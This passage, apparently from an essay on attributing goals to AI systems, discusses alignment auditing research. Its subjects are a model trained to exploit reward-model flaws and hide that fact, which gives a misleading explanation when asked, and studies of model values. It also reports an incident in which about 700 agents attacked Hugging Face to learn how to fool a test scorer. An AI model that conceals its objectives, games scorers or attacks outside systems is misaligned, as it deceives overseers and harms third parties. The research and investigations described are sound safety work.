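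An agent may also reach its goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study of mice in which brain activity tracked how far an animal had progressed through a task. They take it to show that the mice didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. Arghal and colleagues used probes to estimate GPT-OSS-20B's distance to the goal, with an average error of about three steps, and this distance information might play a similar role in the model.

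### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knows the true goal of most models, so nobody can check whether a method has found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have a particular goal and asking other researchers to find it.

The goal concerned *reward models*, networks that imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

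The model also began to exploit the other five flaws, although the second stage of training had not rewarded it for this. It exploited new flaws described in news articles in its prompt, and did so more than when the articles described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues conclude that its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They say a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not meet in training. The correct answer to the audit was therefore an attributed goal, which they established by testing the model's behaviour in new situations.

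Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Some used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity down into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. The table shows how many hours a team took to discover that the model knew about the invented flaws.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
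| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features, and conversations designed to draw out secrets | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Conversations designed to draw out secrets, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The decisive advantage was access to the training data, which contained a small number of the made-up documents. The third team succeeded without using the model's internals. The first team had succeeded quickly by giving the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looking at which features became active. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes a further test in which an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar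 meaning found the same documents just as well.

Internal evidence was more useful when the researchers started from a single odd behaviour. In one example, the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe also responded to text about flaws in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and found that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate.

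This is stronger evidence than the probes in the grid study, because it connects a representation to the behaviour it produces. When an auditor asked the model why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model gave a vague answer about depth of flavour, which this evidence shows was misleading.

The intervention doesn't settle exactly what the model's goal is. Some of the made-up documents described AI tools that already behaved in the flawed way, so a model that copied what it had read about other AI systems would do many of the same things. The comparison with mathematicians is evidence against a general tendency to copy, but it doesn't rule out this narrower kind. Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how precisely to specify a goal therefore still arises, even when researchers can inspect the model's features.

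It is also unclear whose goal the auditors found. A language model can write as many characters, and its developers mainly train the one that answers users. When the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, the "user" it played was less secretive than the assistant and sometimes asked questions directly related to the hidden objective. Anthropic suggests that a model's characters may share knowledge but not objectives. If so, a feature inside the network might be part of one character's goal but not another's.

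Marks and colleagues warn that their test may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data, because a few documents stated the crucial facts. A real model's goals might come from faint influences spread across its training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model and its data so that others could try methods on it, and *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on further models with hidden behaviours. Such tests can show that a method finds goals that somebody planted, but it is harder to check whether the method would also find goals that arose by accident, because there is no known answer to compare its findings with.

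### Do models have coherent values?

The audit concerned one specific objective. In the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues make the broader claim that language models have coherent value systems of their own. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, fitted a utility function to the answers, and reported that larger models gave more coherent answers.

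A utility function that fits a model's answers is an attributed goal. The fit shows that the answers are coherent, since random answers would not fit any ranking well, but coherence has several possible explanations. A model that predicts what a typical person or chatbot would say could also answer consistently, just as an actor can keep a character's opinions straight for a whole play. The form of the question can also affect the answers. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to pick option A carried the habit over to moral dilemmas, so a study of preferences has to present each pair of options in both orders.

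It matters more whether the fitted values predict what the model does when it acts. A person can consistently say that health matters more than money and still work through every weekend. The case for calling the fitted values the model's own would be stronger if its choices between written outcomes also predicted how it spent its effort in a task like the block-building one. Everitt and colleagues, however, raise the possibility that language models may not be best understood as agents at all, and highly coherent answers to a questionnaire would not refute this.

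### Motives in writing

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an observer evidence that a mouse or a CoinRun agent can't provide. A serious incident in July 2026 shows how much this evidence can establish. During a test of hacking ability, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They might have been trying to steal the answers to the test, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

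METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judges in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer. Its investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as messages the agents had sent one another. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents wrote down for joining the attack, but that other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and shared resources.

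The agents' circumstances support the same conclusion. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, there was no such check. Given their belief, more answers would be of little use and information about the scorer would be valuable. An observer who assumed that the agents knew the facts would be puzzled, because the agents could have submitted the answers they had. Like that of the hiker who walks to a dry well, the agents' behaviour makes sense only given a mistaken belief, which in this case was there in writing.

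Written reasoning may still not reflect what produced an action. The three-billion-parameter model in Mishra and colleagues' study often reasoned its way to the right answer and then chose another. In the Hugging Face case, METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and it found falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Its judgement is fairly convincing because the stated reasons of the agents it studied fit their situation and what they did with their time.

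Both motives that METR compared were instrumental. Stealing answers and fooling the scorer are two ways to get a passing score, and many of the agents had tasks they could not pass honestly. The records are good evidence of which means the agents chose, but much weaker evidence of whether they pursued a passing score for its own sake, as a stand-in for obeying their instructions, or simply because their training had made them likely to work towards it.
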